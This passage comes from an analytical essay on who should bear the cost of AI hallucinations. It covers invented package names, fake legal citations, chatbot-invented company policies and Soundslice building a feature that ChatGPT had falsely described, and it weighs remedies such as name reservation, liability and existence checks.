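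The critics have a good practical point. Under the rule quoted in *Unclaimed Package Question*, PyPI removes empty packages as name squatting, and when an owner deletes a project, anyone can take its name. A ban by the administrators avoids both problems. Some defensive packages also do more than hold a name. The page for PyPI's *mcp-verify* helpfully warns visitors that an AI hallucination may have sent them there. But according to its description, the package also "attempts to clean up the agent environment", so anyone who installs it by mistake would still be trusting a stranger's code.

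Reserving names works only if the same invented names recur and somebody controls who can register them. It would do little for scholarly references. Topaz and colleagues found that models usually made up a new reference instead of repeating one already in print, so a list of known fakes would mainly catch copies. Court decisions don't need to be reserved because strangers can't publish them, and warning labels in legal databases already deal with known fakes. A company can do something similar by publishing a denial. If Anysphere's terms had stated that customers could use any number of devices, both Sam and the customers could have found the correct answer.

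### Making the cheapest checker pay

Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the *cheapest cost avoider*. Having to pay for the loss gives that party a reason to prevent it. For court filings, that party is usually the person who signs, and for invented policies it is the company. The sanctions in *Mata* and the damages in *Moffatt* both follow this logic, though neither case shows how much behaviour changes afterwards.

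Authors can check references with the least effort, followed by the publisher. But the harm from invented references is spread over many readers, and few of them lose enough to sue. Rejecting the manuscript works better than lawsuits because it penalizes the authors without anyone having to prove a loss.

Deciding who should pay for the harm is hardest with packages. A registry can check names cheaply, but PyPI is mostly maintained by volunteers and doesn't guarantee its service. If it had to pay for every malicious upload, it might have to charge publishers or shut down. The attacker deserves to pay but may be impossible to find. Companies that sell coding agents seem better candidates, at least when their agents install packages without asking. They decide what an agent may install on its own, they can add a check once for all their customers, and they can afford to pay.

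### Making the invention real

Sometimes the easiest remedy is to create what the model described. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how Soundslice did this. The website turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. While checking its error logs for images that scanned badly, Holovaty began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed as plain text, a format Soundslice had never supported.

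He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played. He considered posting notices telling users to ignore ChatGPT, but decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write in 2025. The company also updated its website to mention the new feature. He was glad to help people but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way".

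404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* called this "gaslight driven development". Other programmers compared ChatGPT to an overeager salesperson whose promises the developers then have to keep, and Holovaty agreed, according to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice so often*. The comparison overlooks that a company can train or dismiss its own salesperson, whereas Soundslice had no control over ChatGPT. Soundslice bore the burden of someone else's mistake, which is the opposite of placing that burden on whoever can check most easily.

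Unlike Soundslice, BMW Toronto had chosen the chatbot whose offer it honoured. It also settled with one customer who had relied on a specific price, at a cost of about C$7,000. Soundslice owed its visitors nothing. It built the importer once for everyone who came later, so people who had already tried the feature and left benefited only if they returned.

Both remedies worked because the company controlled what the model had described. With packages, a helpful developer can publish working code under an invented name as easily as an attacker can publish malware.

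Nobody can do the same for a court decision. A precedent has authority because a court decided a real dispute before the lawyer cited it. A judge could adopt the rule from *Varghese*, but that would be a new decision with different parties and a later date, and the brief in *Mata* would still have cited a case that didn't exist. A lawyer can sometimes find a real case for the same rule. In the English prosecution of the 14-year-old boy, several legal principles attributed to *R v J* were uncontroversial, so real authorities for them presumably existed.

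A study's value as evidence depends on somebody having done the research. If an author has cited an invented drug trial, a laboratory could run that trial now, but it might find that the drug doesn't work. Until the results are in, the author has no evidence for the claim, and writing a paper to match the invented title would be fraud.

### When an existence check protects

The cases so far suggest that checking whether an item exists generally protects people only if they check before acting, use a record that outsiders can't add to, and then read the item. Each of these conditions has exceptions.

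A late check can still help if somebody can undo the act. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge had already signed the order when the wife's side exposed the fake cases, and the appeals court cancelled it. After Moffatt's trip, Air Canada could still have compared its bot's answer with its policy and paid the refund. The *International Dental Journal* corrected its garbled reference after publication. There is much less time with packages, but many of the malicious ones in the August 2026 npm campaign ran their code only when a program loaded them, so a check between installation and first use could have worked.

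A record that outsiders can add to is also more useful than the rule implies. A lookup in November 2026 would still have correctly exposed about 99% of Churilov's invented names, though the remaining 1% includes any name an attacker has claimed. Outsiders can add to scholarly indexes too, by posting preprints, but few would gain anything from writing a paper just to make someone else's invented reference look real. Outsiders' motive to add to a record therefore matters as well as their ability to do so.

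Reading an item matters when it is real but may not support the claim. No reading is needed when the item doesn't exist, as with the invented references that ACL's organizers found. Developers who install from a reviewed list don't have to read the code either, because a colleague has read it.

Even a check that meets all three conditions can fail. A lawyer could have read all of Judge Neals's opinion on the court's own docket without learning that some of the quotations were false. The lawyer would have had to open the cases Neals cited to find that out. Likewise, a Cursor customer could have read all of Anysphere's published terms without learning whether the one-device rule was real, so the only useful check was to ask a person at the company.
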